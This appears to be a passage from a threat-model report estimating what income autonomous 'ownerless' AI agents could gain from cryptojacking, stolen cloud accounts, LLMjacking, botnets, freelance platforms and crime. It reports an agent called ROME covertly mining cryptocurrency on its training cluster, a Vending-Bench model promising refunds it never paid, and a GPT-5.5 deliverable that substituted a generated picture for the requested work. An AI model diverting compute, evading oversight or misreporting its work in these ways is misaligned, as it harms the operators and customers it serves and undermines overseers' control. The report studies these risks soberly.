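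Criminals moved to coins that ordinary computers could still mine, above all Monero. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, examined 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and found about 1.2 million connected with mining. They grouped the samples into campaigns that shared addresses or servers, then looked up what mining pools had paid each campaign. The 2,235 campaigns with known payments had mined about 741,000 Monero, or 4.37% of the coins in circulation, worth about $58 million at the prices on the days of payment. The payments run from July 2014 to April 2019, so these campaigns together made about $12 million a year.

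That total leaves out mining in web browsers and mining through pools that don't publish their payments. It also depends heavily on timing. One campaign mined 42,000 Monero coins worth $323,000, while another mined 22,500 worth $5 million, because the price had risen steeply in between. Mining income is as unequal as ransomware income. One campaign mined 22% of the coins, the top ten mined more than all the others combined, and 99% of campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each.

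The $12 million figure shouldn't be used for 2026, because Monero now creates coins more slowly. Since 2022 it has paid miners a fixed 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 158,000 coins a year. At an assumed price of $300 a coin, all Monero miners, honest or not, share about $47 million a year. If stolen computers still mined 4.37% of the coins, they would earn $2.1 million. A different coin price would change these amounts, but at any given price the total payout limits what stolen computers can earn, because adding more of them only increases their share. Ethereum, the most valuable coin mined on graphics chips, ended mining in 2022.

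### How much of a theft turns into cash

Charles Parks defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million worth of computing power between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, or less than 29 cents for each dollar of computing. A court later ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a car (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*).

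The security firm Sysdig found a much worse rate for TeamTNT, a group that mines on other people's cloud servers. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) attributes $8,100 in coins to the group and $430,000 in costs to its victims, or $53 for every dollar mined. Dark Reading's *Container Supply Chain Attacks Cash In on Cryptojacking* reports that Sysdig based the cost figure on an estimate that mining one Monero on a single Amazon server cost the victim $11,000. At that rate, $430,000 corresponds to about 39 coins. The ratio is therefore calculated from the cost of one kind of server, not from victims' actual bills. Parks probably did better because he mined Ethereum's currency as well as Monero, in a year of high prices.

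Victims' costs were 3.5 to 53 times the thief's cash income in these two cases, but they can be a fair measure of the rent a thief saves by using the machines for computing. An eight-chip B200 server rents for about $707 a day at the index price and can run 196 copies of V4 Pro. Mining on it as inefficiently as in these two cases would bring in $13 to $200 a day before laundering. Agents that need more copies of themselves would gain far more by running them on the stolen server than by mining.

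### What a million home computers could compute

A botnet's computing power depends on how many of its computers have a suitable graphics chip, how fast the chips are and how long they are available. The table is for a hypothetical botnet of a million home computers. Many have only basic graphics built into the main processor, so the table counts only those with a separate graphics chip that has at least 8 GB of its own memory. The percentages and hours are assumptions that an analyst with survey data should replace.

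| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with a usable graphics chip | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Hours a day online and free | 2.4 | 6 | 12 |
| Chips available at any moment | 5,000 | 37,500 | 150,000 |
| Peak speed compared with an H100 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| H100-equivalents | 100 | 1,125 | 7,500 |

The low figure for hours is close to that for ZeroAccess, a 2013 botnet with an estimated 9 million infected computers, about a million of which were online at a time. Folding@home, which runs on spare computer time donated by volunteers, provides a rough check on the totals. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. That equals the peak speed of about 2,500 H100s, which is between the middle and high figures.

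Renting 1,125 H100s at $2.82 an hour each would cost $28 million a year. The botnet is worth much less than that, because small chips scattered over the internet can't do most of the work that H100s do in a data centre.

The first obstacle is memory. K2.6's parameters take up 500 GB at 4 bits each, so holding them would take 63 computers with one 8 GB graphics chip each, with almost nothing left for working memory. The computation for each token would have to pass through all 63 computers in turn. If each step over the internet took 50 milliseconds, a token would take just over three seconds, about 110 times as long as at the 35 tokens a second assumed earlier. Serving several agents at once would raise the chain's total output but would not make any of them faster.

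A chain of home computers would also break often. Even if each computer had only a 1% chance of going offline in a given hour, the chain would have a 47% chance of losing at least one of its 63 computers in that hour. Owners switch off their computers far more often than that.

Small models avoid both problems. An 8 GB chip can hold a model of about 14 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so the botnet in the middle case could run about 37,500 copies, one per computer. These copies could do simple, repetitive work but wouldn't be near-frontier. The best gaming chips have 32 GB and can hold considerably better models, but few home computers have one.

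### Training over slow links

Training requires much more communication between chips than running a model does. The chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the parameters, and share their adjustments before starting the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Internet bandwidth is 100 to 1,000 times lower than bandwidth inside a data centre, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*. Pluralis, which develops training over the internet, argues that no basic technical barrier rules it out.

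Epoch AI calculated that the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. These connections typically upload 60 megabits a second, so each exchange of adjustments would take about eight days, and the run needs 235,000 exchanges.

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a way around this. Each participant keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps before sharing the combined adjustments. In their tests, this cut communication 500-fold with a small loss of quality. It would cut the time in Epoch's example from 5,000 years to ten, and sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it further to 15 months. Epoch therefore doubts that bandwidth will limit such training soon, although nobody has tested all the available methods together at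 large scale.

The loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held for 10,000 participants, they would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Memory is a harder limit for a botnet. As a rule of thumb, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a graphics chip with 8 GB could train a complete copy of a model with at most 500 million parameters. Participants in the best-known training runs over the internet needed much more than 8 GB. The memory figures in the table are calculated from model size, and the other details come from Epoch.

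| Run | Model | What each participant had to hold |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, trained from scratch | A complete copy for training, about 160 GB |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion parameters, further training of a published model | For most participants, a copy to run, about 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter |
| Covenant72B | 72 billion parameters, under way in December 2025 | A complete copy for training, about 1,150 GB |
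| Pluralis' Protocol Model | 8 billion parameters | Only a part of the model |

Training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Participants repeatedly worked alone for about 38 minutes and then exchanged adjustments for seven. The model would score about 98 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 152 for K2.6. A small model trained in the ordinary way with similar computation does about as well, so most of the gap comes from how little computation the run used.

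INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better because its more than 800 participants mainly generated attempts at tasks, and each attempt is independent of the others. This makes further training of a modest open-weight model the most realistic kind of training for a botnet. But INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model would need 16 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, twice what the chips assumed here have.

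Pluralis' method splits a model among participants, so it would work on small chips. Training V4 Pro this way would require about 3,200 of them just to hold one copy of the model, which is 200 times the size of the one Pluralis trained. At its theoretical peak speed, the middle-case botnet could supply the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP needed to train V4 Pro in about 100 days. At 30% utilisation, a reasonable figure for a data centre, it would need 11 months. At 3%, a guess for home connections, it would need nine years.

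Research on training in several places at once doesn't always apply to botnets. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a run over several data centres from communities that train over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives an example of the corporate kind, a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would have a vast number of closely connected chips, so the run's success would be little evidence of what infected home computers could do.

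Even networks of willing participants have far less computing power than the leading laboratories. The largest active network Epoch found in December 2025 was Templar, which was training Covenant72B at an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. This is about what 2,300 H100s achieve at 40% utilisation, and about 1/300 of the speed of the largest AI data centres. Epoch found that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but it didn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

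### Stolen cloud accounts and model access

A thief who gets into the right cloud account avoids these problems, because the chips are already in a data centre with enough memory and fast connections. The $3.5 million that Parks stole would rent about 210 H100s for eight months at the index price. It could instead rent 20 eight-chip B200 servers for the same period, enough to run about 4,000 copies of V4 Pro, whereas a botnet of a million home computers couldn't run one copy at a useful speed.

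Some thieves use a victim's account to access a closed model rather than taking over chips, which Sysdig calls LLMjacking. In May 2024, Sysdig put the potential cost to a victim at more than $46,000 a day. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) explains that this was a worst case, in which the thief uses Claude 2 up to the account's limits in several regions at once. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the potential cost to more than $100,000 a day. It reported that some thieves wanted access for themselves, while others sold it to people whom AI companies had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries.

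The earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 was $7.56 an agent-hour. At that rate, $46,000 a day would pay for about 250 agents running nonstop, and $100,000 a day would pay for about 550. Stolen access is the only theft discussed here that could give ownerless agents a closed frontier model. But the agents would never have the model's parameters, and they would all stop as soon as the victim or the developer closed the account.

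These daily sums are easy to misuse. Multiplying $100,000 by 365 gives $36.5 million, but no single victim is likely to ignore such a bill for a year. The calculation should be:

yearly value = value per day × days before discovery × number of accounts taken in a year

If a theft lasted three days on average, agents would need about 120 accounts a year, one after another, to keep stealing $100,000 worth of computing power a day. Each account would also need spending limits as high as those in Sysdig's worst case. Parks' fraud lasted eight months, but it averaged only about $14,000 a day.

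### The agent that mined during training

At least one AI agent has already diverted computing power without instructions to do so. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud service flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred over several runs, they checked the agent's records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which it was running code. They concluded that the agent had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks neither included nor required mining.

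Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) says the agent "went rogue" and started a side hustle. The researchers' account supports the unauthorised mining but doesn't establish that the agent was trying to support itself. They describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Their account of the incident doesn't include the amount mined or how long the mining lasted, so it can't help estimate income. It does show that an agent could take computing power from a company's own training cluster, and that ordinary network monitoring caught this agent.

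### A range for stolen computing power

The estimate below combines cloud theft with mining on a botnet of a million home computers. It uses the victim's cost as a proxy for the rent that agents would save through cloud theft, and converts that cost to H100s at $2.82 an hour.

The low case for cloud theft assumes that TeamTNT took a year to accumulate its $430,000. The middle case extends Parks' fraud to a full year, and the high case assumes $100,000 a day all year, with a new account replacing each one that closes. For mining, the low case uses the later rate per computer in Huang and colleagues' study, and the middle case is 4.37% of new Monero at $300 a coin. The high case is the income of the largest campaign that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found, which made $20 million in just under three years. Earning at that rate today would take about 15% of all new Monero at $300 a coin.

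| Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and model access, as rent saved | $0.4 million | $5.3 million | $36.5 million |
| The same in H100-equivalents | 17 | 210 | 1,500 |
| Mining on home computers | $0.7 million | $2.1 million | $7 million |
| Total value | $1.1 million | $7.4 million | $44 million |

Agents could spend only the mining income elsewhere, and they could still lose some of it to laundering and seizures. The rent saved is useful only if the agents have work for the extra copies. The H100 figures are probably too high, because large cloud companies charge more than the index price and some of the stolen servers had no AI chips. In the high case, the thieves would have access only to a closed model, so they couldn't use the 1,500 H100-equivalents to train their own.

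The range doesn't include the takeover of a large AI data centre, which would be worth far more. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that many for a day would cost $20 million and provide 7.2 million GPU-hours, about four-fifths of the estimate for training V4 Pro. None of the thefts described here was close to that size, and the operator would probably notice within hours if all the chips stopped doing their assigned work.

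## Estimating income from freelance and gig work

Ownerless agents could also sell their labour. Clients on freelance platforms post jobs such as designing a logo, cleaning up a recording or writing a program, and a freelancer can do most of them without meeting anyone. Unlike ransoms, payments for honest work don't need laundering, so there is no laundering cost to deduct. The agents' income would depend on how much clients spend, how many of the jobs agents can do well enough to get paid, and how much profit remains when anyone can sell the same work.

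### What clients spend

Upwork, the largest general freelance platform, handled about $4.0 billion of client spending in 2024. Fiverr, its main rival, had 3.6 million active buyers who spent an average of $302 each, or about $1.1 billion in total. Together, that is about $5.1 billion a year. Smaller platforms would raise the total somewhat.

Two figures often used in place of this one are unsuitable here. Upwork's revenue, about $770 million in 2024, counts only the commissions and fees the platform keeps. An Upwork survey put the 2023 earnings of all American freelancers at $1.27 trillion, but that total includes consultants with long-standing clients and people who do manual work. An anonymous agent could compete for very little of it.

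Freelancers can deliver nearly all the work on these platforms online, but nobody has tested AI agents on all of it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and kept 43. It dropped local photography because the work must be done in person, search-engine optimisation because the results take too long to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. The final set of projects covers 23 categories. If clients spent equally on all 64 categories, those 23 would account for about $1.8 billion of the $5.1 billion. The other $3.3 billion includes some work that agents do well, such as back-end programming, so the estimate below starts from the full $5.1 billion.

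### Real projects, judged as a client would

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence on how much of this work agents can do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them supplied by freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes the original brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis, among other work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones raise the average price to about $600.

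An agent gets the project's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%, an earlier figure for the same model. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. Their spending limits were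 higher too. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a limit of $30 per project for the original tests, and the limits in July were $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

The last column below divides the spending limit by the success rate, because an agent has to pay for its failures too.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Spending limit per project | Most it could spend per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
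| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |

An agent that took every project and spent up to its limit would at best have broken even at the average price of $600. Actual spending was lower, since the Center for AI Safety set the July limits high enough that few projects would reach them. Still, the most successful agent wasn't clearly the most profitable.

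The share of projects an agent succeeds on also overstates its share of the money. Manus succeeded on six projects worth $1,720, which is 1.2% of the total value of $143,991. The six agents in the original test had 25 successes between them, worth an average of $231 each. This pattern may not hold for newer models, because the Center for AI Safety found that they did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Fable 5's share of the money was therefore probably between 6% and 16%.

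No open-weight model appears in these results. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on this kind of work, as they do on Epoch AI's general index, the best of them in November 2026 would do about as well as Fable 5 did in July. This is a guess, because much of the work involves operating design software by sight, and open-weight models may be further behind at that.

### How far a score is from a payment

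Nobody paid the agents the "dollars earned" that Mazeika and colleagues report. Clients had paid that money to human freelancers years before. The agents also didn't have to find a client, agree on a price or ask what an unclear brief meant, and the test excludes any work that involves talking to the client.

The dollar figures in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, are further from actual payments. The benchmark consists of 1,488 programming jobs that the company Expensify posted on Upwork, for which it paid $1 million in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at launch, was credited with about $403,000, and current models would probably do much better. But about $585,000 of the million is for tasks in which the model only picks the best of several proposals by human freelancers. If it picks correctly, it is credited with the price of the whole job, which no client pays a freelancer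 just for choosing. In the remaining tasks, the model writes code and automated tests check it. These tasks are closer to real jobs, though they all come from a single company.

Business simulations have no real customers. In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench, a model runs an imaginary vending machine, orders stock by email and sets prices. In the second version, the model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. According to Andon Labs, it had promised some customers refunds and never paid them. A real business that did this would soon lose money to disputes, so part of the score came from conduct that a payment company would punish.

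Partial credit is another source of error, because a freelance client may pay nothing for two-thirds of a floor plan. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, which does not mean they could do 65% of the jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

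Even a perfect score would not fully close this gap. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job.

### Agents that have done business

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small real-world shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that sold online for $15. In a second phase, with newer models and better software, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Its customers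 were largely Anthropic employees, who had reasons to buy from it that strangers wouldn't share.

The 72-hour trial described earlier is a closer match for ownerless agents because its seven models had to find their own customers, and they earned nothing. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a more promising start. Its author told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning, and read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. This shows that a model can produce something to sell, but the article reports no sales. If the business made $20,000 a year, that would pay for running one copy of K2.6 nonstop, which costs about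 $13,000 a year at the API price.

Anyone can look up what an agent's cryptocurrency wallet has received, but the ledger doesn't show why the money arrived. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, the chatbot mentioned earlier. Other people then created a novelty coin inspired by its posts and sent some to its wallet, where the coins were soon worth millions of dollars on paper. Neither sum was payment for work. The coins also had a market price only as long as speculators wanted them, and selling a large holding at once would have lowered that price.

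An analyst should sort such a wallet's receipts into payments from customers, gifts, proceeds from selling coins, and transfers from the developer. Only customer payments can support a forecast of income from work. Automaton, which is supposed to pay for its own servers, has no published earnings. Without audited accounts or a ledger that identifies paying customers, there is almost no evidence of steady income from work.

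### Why competition would reduce the profit

Suppose an open-weight model becomes good enough to design logos that clients accept. Anyone can download it, including freelancers, software companies and the clients. As long as logos sell for much more than they cost to make, more people will offer them, and each can win customers by charging slightly less. The price falls until it barely covers computing, failed attempts and the work of dealing with clients. Most of the benefit then goes to the people who buy logos.

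Mazeika and colleagues track this effect with "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of all 240 projects falls when the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, does each one. The six projects that Manus completed had cost clients $1,720. At the $30 limit, an agent could do them for $180 or less, so clients would save at least $1,540, or about 1.1% of the cost of all 240. Autoflation leaves out the cost of the agents' failures, which a seller would also have to recover, so prices would fall by less than this percentage.

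There are three replies to this argument. The first is that agents could undercut firms that have costs beyond running a model. A design agency pays salaries, rent and taxes, and the human work in the Remote Labor Index cost about $22 an hour, compared with $0.15 to $1.51 an hour for an agent. This difference would help agents take work from agencies, but it wouldn't help them compete with a client who runs the same model. Agencies also spend some of their money on things clients value, such as having someone to hold responsible when the work is bad.

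A stronger reply is that prices take time to fall. Clients don't immediately know what a new model can do, and many will keep paying a freelancer they know. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, so AI keeps becoming able to do new kinds of work, and whoever sells that work first can charge close to the human price. But sellers using closed models would usually be first. If open-weight models catch up four months later, ownerless agents would miss the most profitable period for each new kind of work, though prices might still be well above cost.

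An agent has no living expenses, so Rohlf argues that pennies per transaction may be enough for a machine that works around the clock, even where a person couldn't live on the income. He is right that agents could survive on work that people give up, but this wouldn't make them richer, because they would also compete with other copies of the same model that have equally low expenses.

Rohlf also mentions bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws, which can reach tens of thousands of dollars. A single $20,000 reward would run one copy of K2.6 for a year and a half at the API price. Agents could not underbid each other, because the company sets the reward in advance. However, companies generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and thousands of agents searching the same software would mostly find flaws that someone else had already reported.

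### Identity checks, disputes and withheld payments

Freelance platforms check users' identities, hold payments for a time and can close accounts. All of this lowers the income an agent can expect, so an estimate should account for it. All seven models that AISI tested in 2025 failed its simulated identity check. Newer models may do better, but if a platform later rejects an account, the agent can lose the money in it. If a person holds the account, that person controls the income and may keep some or all of it. North Korean remote workers have earned income under false identities for years, but they have state support.

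The loss from closed accounts depends on how long each account lasts and how much income the platform is holding when it closes the account. If accounts last 13 weeks on average and the agents lose two weeks' income each time, they lose 2/13 of their income, or about 15%. Each new account would also start without reviews, which would make it harder to win work.

Bad work would get an account closed sooner. In the original tests, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some deliverables had several faults. In July, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. The brief called for a picture of the redesigned room, but GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator instead. A client who opened the 3D model would probably demand a refund.

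Agents could reduce disputes by checking their work and submitting only what seems good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that could do this and tested it against human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge approved every project that people accepted, only about 35% of the work it approved would satisfy a client. That is much better than the 6% expected without checking, but a freelancer who disappointed two out of three clients would soon lose their account.

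### Breaking even on one job

The profit from taking on a job is:

profit per attempt = price × success rate × share kept − agent-hours × cost of an agent-hour

If the platform charges 10% and the agents lose 15% of the rest to closed accounts, they keep 76.5% of the price, or $153 for each accepted job at the median price of $200. If every attempt takes 24 hours, the limit in the July tests, each one costs $3.60 at $0.15 an agent-hour, the rate on a full server, or $36.24 at K2.6's API price of $1.51 an agent-hour.

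| Success rate | Income per attempt | Profit on a full server | Profit at the API price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 | $2.52 | −$30.12 |
| 16% (Claude Fable 5) | $24.48 | $20.88 | −$11.76 |
| 40% (hypothetical) | $61.20 | $57.60 | $24.96 |

The agents would break even at a success rate of 2.4% on a full server and 24% at the API price. Both figures fall in proportion to the length of an attempt, so an agent paying the API price would need a success rate of only 6% if six hours were enough. A closed model would cost much more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so an agent writing 126,000 tokens an hour would spend $5.04 an hour on output alone. A 24-hour attempt would cost $121, and the agent would have to succeed on 79% of its $200 jobs to break even.

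By the same formula, competition would lower the price of a $200 job to about $29, the break-even price for agents with a 16% success rate on full servers.

The table leaves out the cost of finding clients. Upwork charges freelancers to submit proposals. Suppose each proposal costs $1.50 and one in 20 wins a contract. Each contract would then cost $30 on average to win, which is more than the $24.48 that an agent with a 16% success rate would make from it. Finding clients could therefore cost more than computing. Agents would have to choose jobs they are good at, such as sound effects, simple images, reports and data collection, but competitors with the same model would also find those jobs easy.

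### From one job to a yearly total

The estimate below multiplies client spending by four judgements. The share of work the agents can do is 2% in the low case, about half of Claude Opus 4.6's rate, because the jobs it completed successfully may be cheaper ones. The middle case uses 8%, half of Fable 5's rate, and the high case uses 40% to allow for much better open-weight models. The next row, the capture share, is the part of that work the agents would win from other sellers. Prices also fall by half in the high case, because if agents could do 40% of the work, everyone else with the same model could too.

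| Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on Upwork and Fiverr | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Share of it that agents could do | 2% | 8% | 40% |
| Capture share | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Prices compared with today's | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Gross takings | $0.2 million | $6.1 million | $102 million |
| Share left as profit | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Net profit | $0.02 million | $2.4 million | $71 million |

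Even the middle case may overestimate the agents' income. Its $12 million of work equals about 61,000 accepted jobs at today's median price. With a 16% success rate, the agents would have to attempt about 380,000 jobs. At 24 hours per job, that would keep roughly 1,050 copies busy all year. The computing would cost $1.4 million on full servers but $14 million at the API price, more than double the gross takings. Unless the agents could tell in advance which jobs they would do well, they would also fail more than 300,000 clients a year, giving the platforms good reason to exclude them.

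## Deciding whether AI agents would share or enlarge criminal income

Without payment fraud, the crimes counted earlier take in between $17 billion and $102 billion a year. Ownerless agents could win part of that money from the criminals who now receive it, or they could take money that nobody now steals. A small model covers both possibilities:

agents' gross takings = present total × growth factor × capture share

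The growth factor is the total in the year being estimated divided by the present total. A factor of 1 means victims pay the same total as now, and a factor of 2 means they pay twice as much. The capture share is the fraction of the new total that goes to ownerless agents. The result is gross takings, before deductions for partners, laundering and seizures.

Suppose total criminal income is now $50 billion a year. Agents would receive $10 billion by taking either 20% of an unchanged total or 2% of a total ten times as large. Observers could easily tell the two cases apart. In the first, complaints and traced payments would stay flat while human criminals lost a fifth of their income. In the second, victims would lose an extra $450 billion a year, and human criminals would collect nearly all of it.

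A rise in total criminal income is therefore evidence only about the growth factor, because human criminals using AI tools would also increase the total. Estimating the capture share requires evidence of who received the money.

### When more attackers exhaust the same victims

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies the economics of fishing to phishing, the theft of passwords through fake emails and websites. Phishers all draw on one pool of money, which refills slowly. Each theft shrinks the pool by at least the amount stolen, and often by more, because the victim becomes more careful with other accounts. More effort brings in more money until the pool is so depleted that further effort reduces the total.

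Independent phishers carry on as long as an hour of phishing pays more than it costs, counting the wages they could earn elsewhere. Newcomers therefore arrive until the average return has fallen to that cost. A single boss controlling all phishing would stop expanding before that point.

To show the effect with invented figures, suppose an hour of effort brings in $100 when almost nobody else is trying, and $1 less for every million hours that all attackers together put in each year. The last two rows use the cost of an agent-hour at K2.6's API price and on a full server.

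| Cost of an hour's effort | Hours a year, all attackers | Total takings a year |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 million | $1.6 billion |
| $50 | 50 million | $2.5 billion |
| $20 | 80 million | $1.6 billion |
| $1.51 | 98.5 million | $149 million |
| $0.15 | 99.9 million | $15 million |

If automation lowers the cost from $20 to $1.51, total takings fall by more than 90%. Agents might then have the whole market, but their takings would only just cover their costs. Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that the more automated phishing is, the lower the barrier to entry and the return.

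The first attackers to automate do make money. If an agent costs $1.51 an hour and an hour of work still earns $20, it makes a profit of $18.49 an hour until competitors automate too. Herley and Florêncio give the example of English privateering in the 1620s, where competition removed the unusual profits within four years. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the early profits from agents might disappear sooner.

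The top of the table shows the opposite effect. When a crime is so expensive that few people attempt it, lowering the cost of effort raises total takings, in this case from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. Herley and Florêncio accept that this can happen if the crime costs too much or something keeps newcomers out. They thought phishing was well past that stage, since about two-thirds of the population had already received phishing emails. An analyst should check whether each type of crime is past that stage too.

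Their own estimate of phishing income was $61 million a year in the United States. They estimated that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a fake site each year, that half of those lost control of the account, and that each victim lost $200. The $200 is a median, which they chose because they distrusted the survey's average of $886. But the total loss depends on the average loss, and using $886 gives $270 million. Both figures are far below the estimate from the survey firm Gartner, which was about 50 times their $61 million.

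### More ransomware attacks, no more money

Ransomware in 2025 is a test of the theory. The Record reports that claimed attacks rose 50%. Payments fell by at most 8%, and may turn out not to have fallen at all once Chainalysis finishes tracing them. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by 33% to 39%. The extra attacks brought in no extra money, as we would expect if the pool were fixed or shrinking.

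The reason is less clear. According to Computing, Chainalysis put the share of victims who paid at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. On those figures, the number of payments fell by about a third in 2025 and the average payment rose.

Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to ransomware, found a much smaller fall in the share of victims who paid. ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025) gives Coveware's figures as 28% in early 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. At those rates, 50% more attacks would have led to about a fifth more payments. The sources also disagree about the size of a typical payment. The median rose more than fourfold according to Chainalysis, but fell according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack.

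The count of attacks is also weak evidence, because it relies on the criminals' own claims. Gangs publish victims' names mainly to pressure those who haven't paid, so if more victims refuse to pay, the number of claims can rise even if the number of attacks doesn't.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* lists Chainalysis' explanations, which include better responses by victims, closer attention from regulators and police action. None of these is that too many attackers exhausted the supply of victims. The cause makes little difference to the growth factor, because more attacks did not bring in more money either way. It matters for a forecast, because police pressure can ease, while victims who have learned to keep good backups will probably continue to do so.

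### Crimes that used to cost too much

The best case for a larger total comes from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They start from a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

Preparing an attack probably costs much less for a program with 10,000 users than for one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals concentrate on popular software. They also treat all victims alike, because studying each one would take too much human work. An attacker usually has to choose between attacking many people and carefully targeting one rich victim. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models remove the need to choose by making careful work cheap. If so, some crimes would move down from the $80 row of the table above.

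They tested parts of this with the models of early 2025. In one test, a model read half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. It found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool found. Using the model cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. A more capable model also worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

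In another test, a model examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and reported flaws in 54. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. Only one of the developers they contacted replied.

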